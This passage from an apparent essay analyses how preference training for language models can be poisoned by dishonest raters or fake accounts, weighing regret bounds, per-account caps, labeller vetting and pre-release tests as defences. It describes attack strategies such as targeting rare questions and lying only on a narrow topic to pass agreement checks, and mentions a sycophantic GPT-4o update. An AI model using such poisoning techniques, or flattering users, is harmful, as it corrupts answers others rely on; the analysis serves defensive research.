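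*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers labellers who can lie about which answer they prefer, but not about how strongly they prefer it. In that limit, ordinary preference training approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue separately. Much of the problem therefore comes from labellers exaggerating the strength of their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate and asking people for more information than a single choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses paying for truthful reports, as in the plumber example. This could be more practical for hired labellers, whom the company already pays, than for ordinary users.

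### One model for everyone

Christiano's guarantee for honest users holds for any number of false reports and doesn't require an honest majority. But it depends on conditions that a language model trained on everyone's feedback doesn't meet.

Most importantly, the guarantees depend on each user getting their own recommendation. In the two-seller example, the service could send a paid account to the bad seller without harming anyone else. If everyone uses the same language model, any change that satisfies an attacker also affects honest users. A shared model also can't treat opposing groups differently, so it has the same problem as a single film score when most raters may be dishonest.

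One fix is to train a separate model for each user, or a small personal adjustment to the shared one. An attacker could then corrupt only their own version, but each version would learn slowly because it gets feedback from only one user. It might be better to train a few candidate models and let an algorithm like Christiano's learn which one suits each user.

Suppose a service has two candidates, shows each user both answers, and uses the votes to decide whose answer to put first. Each vote is then feedback on both candidates. With 10,000 users, 10% of them dishonest, Christiano's bound falls to 0.1 per decision after about 36 votes from each user, ignoring constants. Frequent users could cast that many votes, but many people never rate an answer.

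This approach also addresses another mismatch. Christiano's algorithm chooses from a list of experts, while training adjusts billions of parameters. If we treat every possible setting of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters as an expert, log M is about 78 billion, so the bound √(T log M) guarantees nothing until there have been more than 78 billion votes. The algorithm would also need a weight for every expert, which is impossible.

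Models learn much faster than their parameter counts would lead us to expect. In the previous section's experiments, a few thousand votes were enough to change a model's behaviour. The methods of Di and colleagues and of Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a fixed list of features. But training a language model also changes which features it uses, and false votes could influence that too.

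With a short list of candidates, log M is small, but the guarantee is only as good as the best candidate. If the developer trains every candidate on the same poisoned votes, they may all learn the same false fact. So at least one candidate should be trained on data the attacker couldn't influence.

### Harm on a rare question

Honest-user regret adds up losses over all questions, so a serious failure on one rare question can have too small an effect on it to notice. Suppose losses run from −1 to 1, and an attacker makes the model give a harmful answer to one question in 10,000. The loss on that question rises by at most 2, so the average loss rises by at most 2/10,000, or 0.0002.

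In the main example, with 10,000 users and 20 decisions each, Christiano's full-feedback bound allows an average excess loss of about 0.27 on this scale, over 1,000 times what the attack adds. Each user would have to rate about 36 million answers before the bound fell to 0.0002. Meanwhile, a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give the harmful answer 10,000 times a day.

Giving dangerous answers a much larger loss doesn't solve this. If one harmful answer counts as 10,000 ordinary failures, the attack shows up in the average loss, but the bound also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss.

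The developer could instead require low regret on each topic separately, using the sleeping-experts methods described earlier. This works for common topics but not rare ones. The main example has only 200,000 decisions, so a topic that accounts for one question in 10,000 comes up 20 times, which is far too few to learn which of 10,000 users to believe about it. The developer could rely on users' records on other topics, but an attacker can easily be honest about those.

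Caps are a better fit because they directly limit each account's effect on an answer's score. If no account can move the score by more than 0.01, an attacker needs at least 100 accounts to move it by 1 point.

A cap on each account's influence is harder to enforce for a language model than for a film score. The developer can limit how far each account's votes move the parameters during training, but a small change in the parameters might still cause a large change in one answer.

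### Who is voting, and what they can judge

Most of Christiano's filters also need persistent accounts. With one rating per user, the bound on loss in the main example is about 0.6, where the maximum possible loss is 1.

Lasting accounts are not enough if an attacker can open many of them. A chatbot company could count only votes from paying customers, which works like an entry fee. At $20 per account, 1,000 fake accounts would cost $20,000. That would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a company that wants the chatbot to recommend its products. Limiting the combined influence of all new accounts, as Tournesol does, would help regardless of the attacker's budget.

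Honest users also have to be able to judge the answers. A buyer usually knows whether a parcel arrived, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may not be able to tell a good answer from a dangerous one. If they are confident but mistaken, the regret bound still counts their feedback as accurate.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no settled opinion to report and make up a preference on the spot, especially on the questions of values that matter most. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering out bad raters can therefore have a large effect on what a model learns, even if nobody is lying.

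Christiano's guarantee covers every group of users, including the experts on any subject, so those experts get answers that are good by their own judgment. But that group's guarantee counts only the rounds in which the service answered the experts, so it doesn't protect people who can't judge answers for themselves. A shared model has an advantage here, because a developer can use experts' votes to improve everyone's answers.

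A system can also collect some feedback later, when the user knows more. A programmer can report whether the code still worked a week later, and a student can report an exam result. Such reports are rarer than clicks and take longer to arrive, but flattery should influence them less.

### Vetted labellers and tests before release

Because so many conditions fail, a developer might reasonably prefer ordinary quality control and think it enough to record where every vote came from, hire people who know the subject, and test each model on questions kept out of training.

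Careful hiring has been part of preference training for years. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. OpenAI's researchers tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own and graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts. Labellers could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

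An attacker can't easily create a thousand hired labellers, which avoids the greatest weakness of the robust algorithms. The company can also recheck a labeller's work and delete all of it if something looks wrong. OpenAI's and Cursor's accounts of training on live feedback mention no deliberate attack. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

This is fairly strong evidence for vetting when the workforce is small and the company knows each worker's identity, but weaker evidence that vetting stops a careful attacker. A labeller who lies only about a topic that makes up 1% of the comparisons can still agree with the researchers 99% of the time. A test based on agreement also favours people who share the researchers' opinions. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI's team openly described its aim as "aligning to our preferences".

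Hired experts can't replace users entirely either. Cai and Li point out that users often know more about their own questions than professional annotators do, and that it would be impractical for experts to check every answer. They also argue that a company can't insert test questions with known answers into ordinary conversations, because users write the prompts.

Tests before release are good at finding failures that someone has thought to look for. A random test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one question in 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and would then have to recognise the answer as wrong. Testing dangerous subjects directly is much more efficient, but it wouldn't have caught the invented animal in the attack described earlier.

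For models trained only on hired labellers' votes, vetting and testing are probably enough to prevent most manipulation. They are much less likely to be enough when thumbs-up clicks from millions of strangers go directly into training, as some companies' policies allow. A developer can still learn from those clicks at lower risk by using them only to choose among candidate models that were trained on vetted data and have passed the same tests. At worst, fake accounts could then make the service choose the least suitable of several acceptable models. But users' votes could no longer teach the model anything that none of the candidates had already learned.
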